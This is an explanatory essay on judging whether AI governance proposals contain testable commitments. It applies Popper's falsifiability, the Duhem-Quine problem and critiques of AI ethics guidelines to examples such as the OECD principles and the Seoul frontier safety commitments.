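# How to tell a testable AI governance proposal from an unfalsifiable one

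## What makes a governance proposal testable

AI governance covers the rules, institutions and habits by which companies, governments and other bodies try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Much of it begins as a governance proposal, which is any document that sets out how people should develop, test, limit or oversee AI. It may be a company pledge, a frontier safety framework (a company's policy on severe risks from its most capable models), a bill, a draft treaty or an open letter. Proposals differ in legal force and ambition, and only some contain promises that an outsider could one day catch the author breaking. A reader can check for such promises without legal training.

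An AI company might pledge "We will develop AI responsibly" or "We will publish our test results within 30 days of each release". If the company releases a model on 1 March and its website still has no test results for that model on 1 April, the company has broken the second pledge, and anyone can verify this from the dates.

A company's pledge to act "responsibly" is hard to test because the company can defend almost any likely decision as responsible. It can say that releasing a model early helps outsiders find flaws, that holding the model back shows caution, or that it closed its safety team because safety is now everyone's job. Almost everyone would agree that a company broke the pledge if it knowingly sold a model to a terrorist group, but very few of the decisions a company is likely to make are anywhere near that extreme.

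### Content as what a claim forbids

The idea behind this contrast comes from Popper's (1959) *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, which proposed a criterion for separating empirical science from mathematics, logic and metaphysics. Popper rejected the common view that scientists reach their laws by generalising from observations, because no number of white swans justifies the conclusion that all swans are white, while a single black swan contradicts it. Observations can therefore refute a universal law but never prove one. For this reason, Popper held that a claim belongs to empirical science only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. The book's opening chapter, *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, classes "It will rain here tomorrow" as empirical but not "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow", because no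 weather could contradict the second claim.

Popper defined falsifiability in terms of basic statements, which are statements that a particular observable event happened at a particular place and time. A falsifiable theory unambiguously divides all possible basic statements, true and false, into those that contradict it and those that are compatible with it. The contradicting statements are its potential falsifiers, and there must be at least one. The requirement that the division be unambiguous matters for governance documents. The main problem with a word like "responsibly" is that nobody can say which events begin to contradict it, even if some would.

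The more events a theory rules out, therefore, the more information it carries about the world. Popper wrote of the laws of nature that "the more they prohibit the more they say". A theory carries no information about the events it permits. The 30-day pledge likewise restricts the date of publication but not the quality of the tests, so a company that runs one weak test and posts the result on day 29 has kept its word.

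As Popper explained, this measure cannot rank every pair of claims. One claim is more falsifiable than another if its potential falsifiers include all of the other's and more. A 30-day deadline for results is therefore more falsifiable than a 60-day one, since every delay that breaks the longer deadline also breaks the shorter one, and a 45-day delay breaks only the shorter. But a 30-day deadline for results and a promise of a yearly outside audit rule out different things, and neither set contains the other, so logic alone cannot rank them. A reader can use the comparison to tell whether a company has weakened its own pledge between versions, but ranking two companies' pledges usually also requires a judgement about what matters.

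Claims range from those that rule out nothing to contradictions, which rule out everything. For example, a company that promised both to publish every test result and to keep every test result secret would break its word whatever it did. Between these extremes, the less a claim forbids, the more probable it is as a matter of logic. The easiest way to keep every promise is therefore to promise very little, so we can't judge a record of kept promises without knowing what the promises ruled out.

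### From theories to promises

Popper wrote about theories, but his account extends easily to promises, partly because he compared natural laws to prohibitions. He held that the law of conservation of energy amounts to the statement that there is no perpetual motion machine, so anyone who exhibited such a machine would have shown the law being broken. A commitment binds a named party to do or not do something. Its equivalent of a potential falsifier is the breach condition, the observable state of affairs in which the party has broken its commitment. The 30-day pledge is breached if 30 days have passed since a release and no test results for that release are public. Nobody can write a breach condition for the responsibility pledge without adding something that the company did not say.

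The way we test scientific theories only partly carries over to commitments, which are kept or broken rather than true or false. Scientists should change a theory when an observation contradicts it, but when conduct contradicts a commitment, the conduct is at fault and the commitment may have been a good one.

It also takes fewer cases to show that a promise was broken than to refute a theory. Popper held that a few stray observations are hardly enough to overturn a theory, and asked for an effect that others could reproduce. A promise binds one party on particular occasions, so one missed deadline breaks it. Other people must still be able to check the report, as Popper required. He gave the example of someone who claims to have seen a family of white ravens in the New York zoo. The claim is testable even if the birds have since died, because a doubter can still question witnesses and look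 up documents. Dated copies of a company's web pages similarly let people check whether it missed a deadline.

Someone then has to decide whether the breach occurred. Popper distinguished falsifiability, a logical property of a theory, from falsification, which requires people to accept a report that contradicts the theory. He compared that acceptance to a jury's verdict. Jurors answer a question of fact under rules of procedure, and a higher court can overturn their answer. The comparison works only if the question is definite. Jurors could answer "Did the company publish its results for this model by 31 March?" by establishing the facts, but to answer "Did the company act responsibly?" they would also have to decide what the company was required to do.

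Courts can apply loose standards such as "reasonable care" because they have precedents, opposing counsel and a judge with authority to settle the matter. A vague phrase in a statute may therefore acquire a breach condition as rulings accumulate. A voluntary pledge normally has no such institution behind it, so the same phrase stays vague there.

### "Never" and "some day"

Many promises are impossible to break, or impossible to fulfil for good, because of their grammar alone. Popper called a statement strictly universal if it covers all times and places, as "all ravens are black" does, and strictly existential if it asserts only that something exists somewhere at some time, as "there are white ravens" does. The negation of either kind is a statement of the other kind. One white raven refutes the universal statement and proves the existential one. But nobody can prove the universal statement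 or refute the existential one, because nobody can search all of space and time to make sure that no white raven exists.

Promises inherit this pattern. "We will never train a model on private messages" is universal. One occasion of such training breaks it, while ten clean years leave open what happens in the eleventh. "We will some day let outside researchers inspect our models" is existential. One inspection fulfils it, but no delay, however long, breaks it, because the company can always answer that the day is still to come. (A company, unlike a law of nature, can cease to exist, and on that day the promise does fail. By then there is nobody left to hold to it.)

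Adding a deadline makes a promise testable. "We will let outside researchers inspect our models by 31 December 2027" is kept if an inspection happens by that date and broken if none does. A promise to do something "some day" has the form ∃t F(t), meaning "there is a time t at which the company does F". Its negation, ∀t ¬F(t), covers the whole future. With a deadline T, the promise becomes ∃t ≤ T F(t), and its negation covers only the days up to T, which somebody can examine.

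The most common form in governance documents mixes the two quantifiers. "We will publish test results for every model we release" sets no deadline, though the word "every" makes it sound strict. No release can break the promise, because the results may still be coming, and no run of published results can conclusively confirm it, because another release may follow. This makes it harder to test than a promise of either "never" or "some day". Adding "within 30 days" fixes the problem, because a single late report would then break the promise.

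| Form of promise | What would break it | What would finally fulfil it |
|---|---|---|
| "We will never do X" | One instance of X | Nothing, while the company lasts |
| "We will not do X before 2028" | One instance of X before 2028 | Reaching 2028 without X |
| "We will do X some day" | Nothing, while the company lasts | One instance of X |
| "We will do X by the end of 2027" | The end of 2027 without X | One instance of X by then |
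| "We will do X after every release" | Nothing, while the company lasts | Nothing, while releases may continue |
| "We will do X within 30 days of every release" | One release without X after 30 days | Nothing, while releases may continue |

A promise with no date can still be testable if it is tied to another event. Popper wrote that an existential statement resists refutation only in isolation, and can add to the testable content of a larger system. His example was the chemical element hafnium. The bare claim that an element with atomic number 72 exists gave chemists nothing to test, and their attempts to find it failed until the physicist Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from a wider theory. Promises can become testable in much the same way. On its own, "We will set up an independent review board" can't be shown to be broken. But if the company also promises that "we will not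 release our next model until the board has reviewed it", releasing the model with no board in existence would break the pair. A reader who finds no date should therefore look for some other event that the company has tied to the promised act.

### Blaming something else

At the start of the twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem denied an assumption this account has made so far, that we know what has failed when an expected result does not appear. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Duhem (1954) argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because deriving a prediction also requires many other assumptions, including some about how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the other assumptions is false, but the experiment does not show which. One of his examples is the theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. In Newton's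 version, light should travel faster in water than in air, but the physicist Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Many took this to refute the projectile theory, but strictly it showed only that the hypothesis and the other assumptions could not all be true. Duhem thought that physicists could have kept the projectiles and changed the other assumptions if they had wanted to.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point from physics to all knowledge, and it is now called the Duhem–Quine problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Quine held that a person can keep any belief "come what may" by making large enough changes elsewhere. Two episodes in the same entry show why nobody can simply forbid such changes. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, blamed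 the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune in 1846. They tried the same move when Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, postulating a planet called Vulcan, but Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein later explained Mercury's orbit.

The factual predictions in a governance proposal can be hard to test because supporters can explain away a failure. Suppose a bill rests on the claim that outside testing will reduce serious AI incidents, the bill passes, and reported incidents rise. Its supporters may answer that the testers had too little access, that companies now report incidents they used to hide, or that far more people use the models. Any of these could be true. A failed prediction is harder to explain away if supporters state beforehand which measure they will accept, over what period, and which excuses they will not use.

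The other place is the promises. Even the 30-day pledge leans on assumptions: that the model was a "release" and not a "preview", that a two-page summary does not count as "test results", that the clock started on the day the public got access. A company in difficulty can deny any of them. Popper had catalogued such moves under the name of conventionalist stratagems. A defender can add an assumption made up for the occasion, change a definition, or question the competence of the observer or the theorist. He conceded that no logical analysis of a theory can exclude these moves, and proposed rules of conduct against them. People may change a definition, but they must then treat the theory as a new one and examine it afresh. They may add an assumption if it makes the theory easier to refute, not harder. A company that blames a late report on a slow outside laboratory, and then writes a deadline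 for the laboratory into the pledge, has given its critics one more thing to check. A company that explains that previews never counted has taken one away. (Imre Lakatos, an early critic of Popper, developed a fuller account of which revisions are legitimate, and it bears on companies that rewrite their policies.)

The problem is milder for promises than for theories. A physicist cannot list every assumption behind an experiment, but whoever writes a promise chooses its terms and can define "release" and "test results" before anything goes wrong. If a policy's key terms are still undefined after several rounds of revision, a reader may fairly treat the vagueness as deliberate.

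Someone has to decide when an excuse is no longer reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Larry Laudan replied to Quine in 1990 that rescuing a theory from contrary evidence can be logically possible without being reasonable. The entry adds that this does not refute Quine, who held that the standards of reasonableness can themselves be revised. Duhem left the decision to the "good sense" of physicists and warned that nothing clouds good sense more than passions and interests, so a sound critic of theories must be impartial as well as skilled at experiments. A company that interprets its own pledge has an interest in the decision, which is a reason to ask who, other than the author, gets to apply a proposal's terms.

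### Laudan's objection

Laudan also made the best-known attack on falsifiability itself, pointing out in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (1983) that the criterion lets in far too much. Flat-Earthers, astrologers and water diviners all count as scientific by Popper's standard, so long as they name some observation that would change their minds. Even a doctrine that has failed a test meets the standard, because the failure shows it was testable. Whether a statement is falsifiable depends on what it means, and implies nothing about whether anyone should believe it. Laudan concluded that philosophers should stop trying to separate science from non-science and ask how good the evidence is for each claim. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem*, most who work on the question today agree that Popper's criterion does not succeed in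 separating the two.

This is a strong objection to Popper's definition of science, but a reader of a governance document can accept all of it, because they don't need to decide whether the document is scientific. They need to know whether anyone could tell if the company did not do what it wrote. Boudry (2013) drew a related distinction within the philosophical debate. He thought the "territorial" question of where science ends and philosophy, history or everyday reasoning begins had little importance, but that the question of how to tell real science from its imitations mattered. Laudan also still thought it worth asking when a claim counts as well tested.

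A testable proposal is not necessarily a good one. "We will post a safety newsletter on the first Monday of each month" has a clear breach condition but constrains almost nothing. A bill to ban all computers would be testable but absurd. For a proposal to be substantive, its main commitments must have breach conditions that an outsider could detect, and must rule out something the party might otherwise do. Even then, falsifiability has no bearing on whether the proposal is wise.

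An untestable statement can still be worthwhile. Popper insisted that falsifiability separates two kinds of meaningful statement and was never a test of meaning. "AI should benefit everyone" is a legitimate value statement, though no observation could refute it. Such a statement does harm when it appears where a reader expects a promise. Readers may also be tempted to call only the documents they already dislike "unfalsifiable". Laudan observed that thinkers from Aristotle to Popper had used their criteria of science against chosen opponents. Readers can avoid this by asking the same questions, in the same order, about proposals they support.

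### The order of the checks

After Laudan's attack, work on demarcation seems to have waned and then revived, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science*. Bárdos and Tuboly, in a short book on the subject, describe recent approaches that use several criteria in place of one. Governance documents call for the same treatment, since a promise can have a clear breach condition and still fail because of an exception three pages later, or because nobody outside the company could see the breach. The checks run in this order:

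1. Sort the document's sentences into values, promises and predictions.
2. For each promise, ask whether the wording would let a reader recognise a breach.
3. Look for escape clauses, and for later revisions that loosen the promise.
4. Ask who would see a breach, and what would follow from it.
5. Where the proposal relies on an audit or evaluation, ask whether anyone could have failed it. (Philosophers call a test severe if it would probably have exposed a false claim.)
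6. Score the proposal, and score separately whether the party kept it.

Applying the checks in this order saves work. There is no point looking for escape clauses in a sentence that promises nothing, or asking who would notice a breach that nobody could describe. "We will develop AI responsibly" fails the second check, so a reader can move on to the next sentence.

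## Separating values, promises and predictions

In the first check, the reader marks each sentence of the document as a value statement, a commitment or a prediction, using a different colour for each, and then counts the marks. A value statement is a claim about what is good or important, which evidence alone cannot refute. A commitment is a promise by a named party, like the pledge to publish test results within 30 days. A prediction is a factual claim, not necessarily about the future, that could turn out to be false. "This model cannot help a novice make a pathogen" is a prediction because a test might show otherwise.

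Separating values, promises and predictions matters because people settle disputes about each in a different way. They debate values, check whether promises were kept, and collect evidence about predictions. A reader who has separated them will notice when a company accused of breaking a promise only restates its values, which doesn't address the accusation.

The wording of a sentence can obscure whether it is a value, a promise or a prediction. "We are committed to fairness" sounds like a promise but names no act, so it is a value statement. "We believe that open models make everyone safer" literally describes a belief, but it is better to delete "we believe that" and classify the rest, which is a prediction. Long sentences often need to be split. "Because outside testing reduces accidents, we will have every model tested before release" contains a prediction and a commitment, and the company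 could keep the commitment even if the prediction were wrong. A reader who is unsure can ask who would have to do what, and what could turn out to be untrue. If neither question has an answer, the sentence is a value statement.

### A worked tally

The *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) updates what the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, calls the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its principle on human rights and democratic values has four sentences, addressed to "AI actors", meaning the organisations and people who build, deploy or run AI systems.

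| Sentence, shortened | Kind |
|---|---|
| AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values throughout a system's life | Value statement |
| These values include equality, freedom, dignity, privacy, fairness and labour rights | Value statement |
| They also include tackling misinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting free expression | Value statement |
| To this end, AI actors should put safeguards in place, such as human oversight, in a way that suits the context | Commitment, on a generous reading |

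The tally is three value statements, one commitment and no predictions. The last sentence is a borderline case. It names something to do, and a developer with no safeguards would clearly have ignored it. But a recommendation binds nobody, so a strict reader could count four value statements and no commitments. It is usually better to count a borderline sentence as a commitment at this stage, because later checks will catch weak wording, but readers won't examine a sentence again once they have filed it under values. Two people can quickly find the borderline cases by sorting the same document separately and comparing their marks.

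The tally shows how much of the document the later checks can apply to, which for many ethics documents is very little. It does not measure how much the document restricts a company, because one firm commitment in a hundred sentences can be more restrictive than twenty soft ones.

### What critics found in the ethics documents

Organisations published many sets of AI principles in the late 2010s. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 of them through web directories, Google searches and the references in documents they had already found. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. Two researchers coded the texts and grouped the results into eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, and solidarity in only 6.

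The documents agreed mostly on words. Jobin and colleagues found that they differed on what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom or what it applied to, and how to carry it out. Under the heading of transparency, some authors wanted developers to disclose source code, and others wanted them to disclose how they use data, what their systems cannot do, or how much money they invest in AI. Few authors defined responsibility, and different authors assigned it to developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. Two companies could therefore both endorse transparency while each published what the other kept secret. The sample leaned towards English-language documents and rich countries, and included none issued independently from Africa or South America, so a broader sample would probably have shown more disagreement.

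How often a principle appears in guidelines also doesn't show how important their authors think it is. In *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, Rudschies, Schneider and Simon (2021) compared guidelines by public bodies, experts and private organisations, and found that their priorities differed. They warned that a list of "minimum requirements" built from the most common principles leaves out many contested ones.

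In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared a smaller and more selective set of 21 guidelines that had mattered in international debate, including the OECD's, and recorded which issues each one discussed. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17. (The published version covered 22 guidelines and had similar results, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*.) Length made little difference to how practical a guideline was. The engineering association IEEE's guideline had more than 108,000 words and Microsoft's had 75, and Hagendorff found no notes on technical implementation in either.

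Hagendorff's main complaint was about enforcement. Someone who ignores a guideline may damage their reputation or lose membership of a professional body, but faces few other consequences. He thought this weakness was part of the appeal for companies, since legislators who see a voluntary code may decide they need not pass a law. His table is good evidence of what the guidelines contain, but his account of why companies write them rests on other authors and a few examples, such as the Partnership on AI, whose members include Amazon, Google and Facebook.

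Medicine also runs on broad principles, and there they seem to have done some good. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) asked why the same approach should work less well for AI. He reviewed the output of existing AI ethics initiatives against the literature on medical ethics, and identified four supports that doctors have and AI developers lack:

- **A common aim.** Doctors owe a duty to the patient. Developers at a private company have no equivalent of a patient, and the company's main duty is to its shareholders.
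- **A professional history.** The American Medical Association wrote its first code in 1847, and the profession revised its standards after scandals, including the Nazi experiments on prisoners and the Tuskegee syphilis study.
- **Ways to turn principles into practice.** Ethics committees, licensing boards and professional societies work out what a principle requires in a particular case.
- **Accountability.** A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise. A computing association can only expel a member, who can then carry on working.

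Mittelstadt described moving from high-level principles to mid-level norms and then to specific requirements. Each step requires a new value judgement, so people who agree on the principles may still disagree on the requirements. Fairness is what philosophers call an essentially contested concept, meaning that reasonable people disagree about what it requires because their politics and philosophy differ. Everyone at a meeting may sign a page that calls for fair AI and then disagree about every proposed promise based on it. The popularity of a document's values therefore doesn't show support for its commitments.

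Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, drew the harshest conclusion. He argued from the existing literature, without a sample of his own, that AI principles are meaningless because people dispute their terms, isolated because the industry and its training courses neglect ethics, and toothless because nothing happens to those who ignore them. One of his examples is the council of outside experts that Google announced in 2019 to review its projects against its AI principles. The council would have had no power to stop a project. He also discussed "ethics washing", in which a company uses a show of ethics to improve its reputation and avoid regulation. (Audit-washing is the equivalent with a weak audit in place of a page of principles.)

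Munn has a strong case against many documents, but "useless" goes too far. Among other things, he recommended paying more attention to auditing, which requires some statement of values. An auditor who checks a hiring system for fairness, for example, must first decide what counts as unfair, and that is a disputed question of values.

More recent work has mostly updated the numbers. Nandi (2025), in *Audits as Instruments of Principled AI Governance*, cited a 2023 study of 200 guidelines and policies and still described putting principles into practice as the main difficulty. The philosopher O'Hara (2026), in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*, observed that the law does not require anyone to be ethical. But the law has begun to supply some of the accountability that Mittelstadt found missing. As Nandi noted, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires risk assessments of high-risk systems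 before they go on the market. Such duties specify what counts as a breach, which few of the earlier principles did.

### Does reading a code change decisions?

Every code of ethics implies a prediction that people who read it will act better. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this prediction in an experiment. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the largest professional bodies in computing, describes its code as a basis for ethical decisions.

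The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States to imagine that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. They randomly assigned 78 participants to read that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, with a short version of the code and a link to the full text. The other 90 read only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards. Everyone then responded to 11 short dilemmas by choosing one of two actions or "unsure". Most of the dilemmas came from questions that programmers had posted on an online forum.

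McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any of the 11 dilemmas, among either students or professionals. The result was the same when they left out the two students who had neither opened the code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the page that introduced it.

The experiment cannot support the conclusion Hagendorff drew from it, that the effectiveness of such codes is "almost zero". Some dilemmas left little room for the code to improve answers. When the choice was between copying work data to a personal drive and staying late at the office, 59 of the 63 students chose to stay late. On other dilemmas the groups differed, but the samples were too small to separate an effect from chance. On the dilemma about collecting user data, 28 per cent of students who had seen the code chose the first option, against 44 per cent of those who had not. A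 rough calculation suggests that, on an evenly balanced dilemma, the code would have had to shift the professionals' answers by about 27 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The researchers noted that a larger sample might have yielded significant results, and that they had measured what people said they would do, not what they did.

The control group also read a value statement, the single line about strong ethical standards. The experiment therefore compared one sentence of values with a whole code. It suggests that the extra text added little, but it could not show how either group would have answered with no mention of ethics.

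One result suggested the opposite. A dilemma about software that cheats on tests resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's diesel cars ran cleanly only when they detected an inspection. None of the nineteen students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had agreed to write the software, while students who did not mention it were more willing. The study did not randomly assign students to know about the scandal, so those who follow such news may already have been more careful people. Still, a concrete case of what went wrong may guide a developer better than a principle.

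Studies in other fields have given mixed results. McNamara and colleagues listed six that found fewer unethical decisions where a code was present and two that found no significant effect. Mittelstadt cited a meta-analysis that may explain the difference. It found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but that codes had an effect where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. So when a proposal includes a code of conduct, its sentences about enforcement deserve more attention than the code itself.

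### When a value statement is no fault

*The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) defends principles but accepts that most people can agree on a phrase like "the benefit of humanity" precisely because it carries "few if any real commitments". Its example of a better principle is the pledge by some companies not to develop technology for autonomous weapons. People can hold a company to that pledge, but it applies to only one sector and many people disagree with it. Popper argued that a claim with more content forbids more. A principle that forbids more is also harder to agree on, because each thing it forbids gives somebody a reason not to sign.

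Whittlestone and colleagues nevertheless thought that broad principles were a useful first step, because people can later build professional standards and regulation on them. This does happen, though slowly. In medicine, hospitals and professional boards turned principles into policies that doctors must follow. The OECD's AI principles are a weaker precedent. According to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), G20 leaders welcomed a set of principles drawn from the OECD's text in June 2019, a month after its adoption. The G20 text is another list of principles, so this shows only that value statements spread easily.

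Principles are more useful when the people who write them admit that the principles conflict. A UK House of Lords committee once called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. Whittlestone and colleagues pointed out that some systems diagnose illness more accurately than doctors but may not be able to fully explain their diagnoses. They called such a conflict a tension, and urged people who write principles to name tensions openly and work out how to resolve them in particular cases.

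Naming a conflict between values and saying which takes priority can bring a value statement closer to a commitment. A hospital that writes "we value both accuracy and explanation" has ruled nothing out. If it writes "where the two conflict in diagnosis, we will use the more accurate system and tell the patient that it cannot explain its results", a patient who was not told has grounds for complaint. Some conflicts come from the limits of current technology and may disappear as methods improve, so it makes sense to set a date for reviewing those priorities.

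The legal scholar Elettra Bietti has argued that critics can use the charge of "ethics washing" as a lazy way to dismiss ethics altogether. Someone who calls every mention of fairness a public-relations exercise cannot explain what is wrong with an unfair system.

A value statement is useful when it does something a promise cannot. It can explain the purpose of a document's commitments, which helps people interpret them in cases the drafters did not foresee, and it can rank conflicting goals. It may also be all the drafters can offer, since a group of academics cannot make promises on behalf of Google. It becomes a problem when it is used in place of a promise, for example when a document lists only values under the heading "Our commitments" or cites them as a reason why no law is needed. A reader can test for this by crossing out every value statement. The values did no harm if the remaining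 commitments and predictions still add up to a proposal, but if almost nothing remains, the document does not govern anything, even if its beliefs are admirable.

### Finding the predictions that nobody wrote down

The OECD passage contained no explicit predictions, but the words "to this end" imply that safeguards such as human oversight will protect dignity, privacy and the other values on the list. If overseers tend to approve whatever the system recommends, those values may be unprotected even with the safeguard in place. Most proposals depend on unstated claims like this, and a complete sorting has to include them.

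Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, developed a method for finding them. They first put four questions to a proposal: why govern, what to govern, who governs, and how. They described a proposal that has a goal but no means of reaching it as "merely an aspiration". They then examined how the answers fit together, by asking:

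- Which risks are important, and who should have primary oversight?
- Do the people with assigned tasks exist, and are they able to do them?
- Would the proposed tools achieve the proposal's goals?

They applied the method to five American proposals: OpenAI's 2023 account of its approach to severe risks, a framework called Zero Trust AI Governance from three civil society groups, a paper on regulation by 24 scholars, the California bill SB-1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and a framework from four US senators. The proposals came from groups with very different interests but shared many assumptions. Four of the five depended on there being outside auditors with the capacity and access to examine AI systems, and all five assumed that company disclosures would be useful. Their assumptions about which techniques reduce risk differed much more.

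The assumption about auditors shows why the exercise is useful. Narayanan and colleagues cited research that found that some auditors lacked independence and some audit standards had a poorly defined scope. A proposal could therefore commit clearly to outside audits and still fail because too few competent auditors were available.

Zero Trust, for example, is a proposal by civil society groups to reduce harm by changing companies' incentives. One of its measures is to have independent auditors monitor AI systems after release and publish the results. For this to work, there must be enough independent auditors, they must be able to detect harms with the access they get, and bad publicity must cost a company more than fixing the problem would. These are all predictions that someone could investigate before a legislature adopted the plan.

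In an appendix, Narayanan and colleagues sorted assumptions into four categories. Factual assumptions concern the state of the world, capacity assumptions concern people's expertise and resources, and mechanism assumptions concern whether a technique works. These three are predictions. Normative assumptions, such as the view that governments rather than companies should oversee AI, are value statements, and evidence about auditors cannot settle them. Many arguments over AI policy mix predictions with values. Opponents of a licensing scheme may think that regulators lack the skill to run it, which is a prediction, or that the state should not license software, which is a value. Evidence that regulators are competent would answer only the first objection.

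A plan can depend on an unstated prediction that soon fails. In October 2023 OpenAI assigned part of its research on severe risks to its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI systems in line with human intentions. The plan depended on the team continuing to exist, but by May 2024 the company had disbanded it. A reader who had written down the prediction that the team would still exist in a year could have checked it on a set date.

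CSET's method needs a small addition, which is to attach a date and a measurable outcome to each assumption. Narayanan and colleagues left out the question of when to govern because the proposals rarely discussed the order of their measures. They also noted that it was often unclear whether an assumption was meant to hold already or only later. "Capable auditors will exist" has no deadline, like a promise to act "some day". A testable version would be "by the end of 2027, at least five firms with no financial ties to AI developers will have completed an audit of a leading model". If the proposal's supporters reject that version, the reader can ask them for one they would accept.

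Because readers supply these predictions themselves, they may attribute a foolish assumption to a proposal that doesn't depend on it. One way to check is to suppose the assumption is false and ask whether the proposal could still achieve its goal. For example, SB-1047 required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The bill depended on the assumption that a full shutdown was technically possible, because otherwise developers could not comply. It did not depend on AI companies being dishonest, because honest companies can also have accidents, though some opponents may have thought the bill implied dishonesty.

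## Checking whether the wording would let a breach be recognised

After sorting a document, the reader has a list of promises and can check whether the wording of each would let anyone recognise a breach. A testable commitment states who must act, what triggers the duty, what they must do, by when, and what evidence would show that they did it. The 30-day pledge includes all five. The company must publish its test results within 30 days of a release, and the dated page on its website is the evidence.

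The reader should fill in the blanks with the document's own words, and leave a blank empty if the document has nothing that fits. "Models will be tested for dangerous capabilities before release" looks complete but omits who will do the testing. Some promises, such as a promise never to sell user data, apply all the time, so their trigger is "always".

A commitment can have every blank filled in and still be vague. Two honest people could disagree about whether a company had kept this one: "If a model shows dangerous capabilities, we will promptly take appropriate measures and record them in our files." Ronald Howard, who helped found decision analysis at Stanford, a field that helps people choose under uncertainty, had a test for such wording. He asked his clients to imagine a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past and the future but will not interpret a question. The clairvoyant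 could say whether the thermometer at Orly airport will pass 30°C tomorrow, but could not say whether it will be hot in Paris without first asking what "hot" means.

The test for a promise is whether a clairvoyant who knew every future fact could tell, without interpretation, if the party had kept it. If a company promises to take "appropriate" action "promptly" when a model is "dangerous", the clairvoyant would know everything the company did but would still have to ask what those three words meant.

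The clairvoyance test alone would pass promises that only a clairvoyant could check. Someone who could see inside every server could tell whether a company had kept the promise "We will delete every copy of your messages within 30 days of a request." A user can't see inside the servers, so the evidence blank stays empty, which shows that the user couldn't recognise a breach.

### Three sentences from Seoul

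The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is a set of voluntary promises that sixteen AI companies signed in May 2024. It asked each company to set thresholds at which the risks from its models would become intolerable. It ends by stating that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached these thresholds, so it was evidently meant to be testable. Three of its promises, shortened here, fill in the blanks to very different degrees.

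| Blank | Publish a safety framework | Do not develop or deploy a model if mitigations cannot keep risks below the thresholds | Continually invest in the ability to carry out the commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Each signatory | Each signatory | Each signatory |
| Trigger | None needed | Mitigations "cannot be applied" | None needed |
| Act | Publish a framework "focused on severe risks" | Not develop or deploy | Invest an unstated amount |
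| By when | The next AI summit, in France | Empty | "Continually" |
| Evidence | The published document | Empty | Empty |

A breach of the promise to publish is fairly easy to recognise. The French summit took place in February 2025, and anyone could look for the documents. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published such a policy by December 2025. Six of the sixteen original signatories are not on the list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. The commitments never define a safety framework, so one of these companies might answer that it had published something METR did not count, but the dispute would then be about a particular document that people could read.

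The promise to invest is nearly empty, because a company could keep it by spending a dollar a year.

The promise about thresholds is the most important of the three, and its wording fails this check in several places. Each company sets its own thresholds, so two signatories could treat identical models in opposite ways and both comply. "Cannot be applied" leaves open how much time and money a company must spend before it gives up. "Develop" might cover every experiment or only large training runs. Shortly before the French summit, OpenAI (2025) reported on its voluntary commitments and explained that only models it had itself scored as "high" risk or below, after mitigation, could continue in development.

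The word "risks" also makes a breach hard to recognise, because a risk is a probability of harm and the clairvoyant sees only what happens. If a company releases a model and no disaster follows, the risk may have been one in a million or one in three. A promise to keep risks below a threshold therefore has no breach condition until someone restates it in terms of observable things, such as test scores and decisions.

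### A version that passes

Here is one possible translation, for the danger that a model could carry out cyberattacks. The test and the numbers are invented.

> We will run version 2 of the ABC hacking test on every model each month during training, and again in the week before release. If a model solves 60 or more of the 100 tasks, we will stop training it within 24 hours and will not release it. We will resume only after the laboratory named in Annex A has spent 200 hours trying to make the model attack the practice network in Annex B, and has reported that the model never did. We will publish every score and report within seven days and give the laboratory our training logs.

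The clairvoyant could judge this by counting tasks and looking at a clock. Without the opening sentence, the company could avoid reaching 60 by not running the test.

This clarity burdens the company, which may have to stop an expensive training run because of a false alarm and can't restart it until an outsider agrees. The burden can be large. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that tightening security in its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

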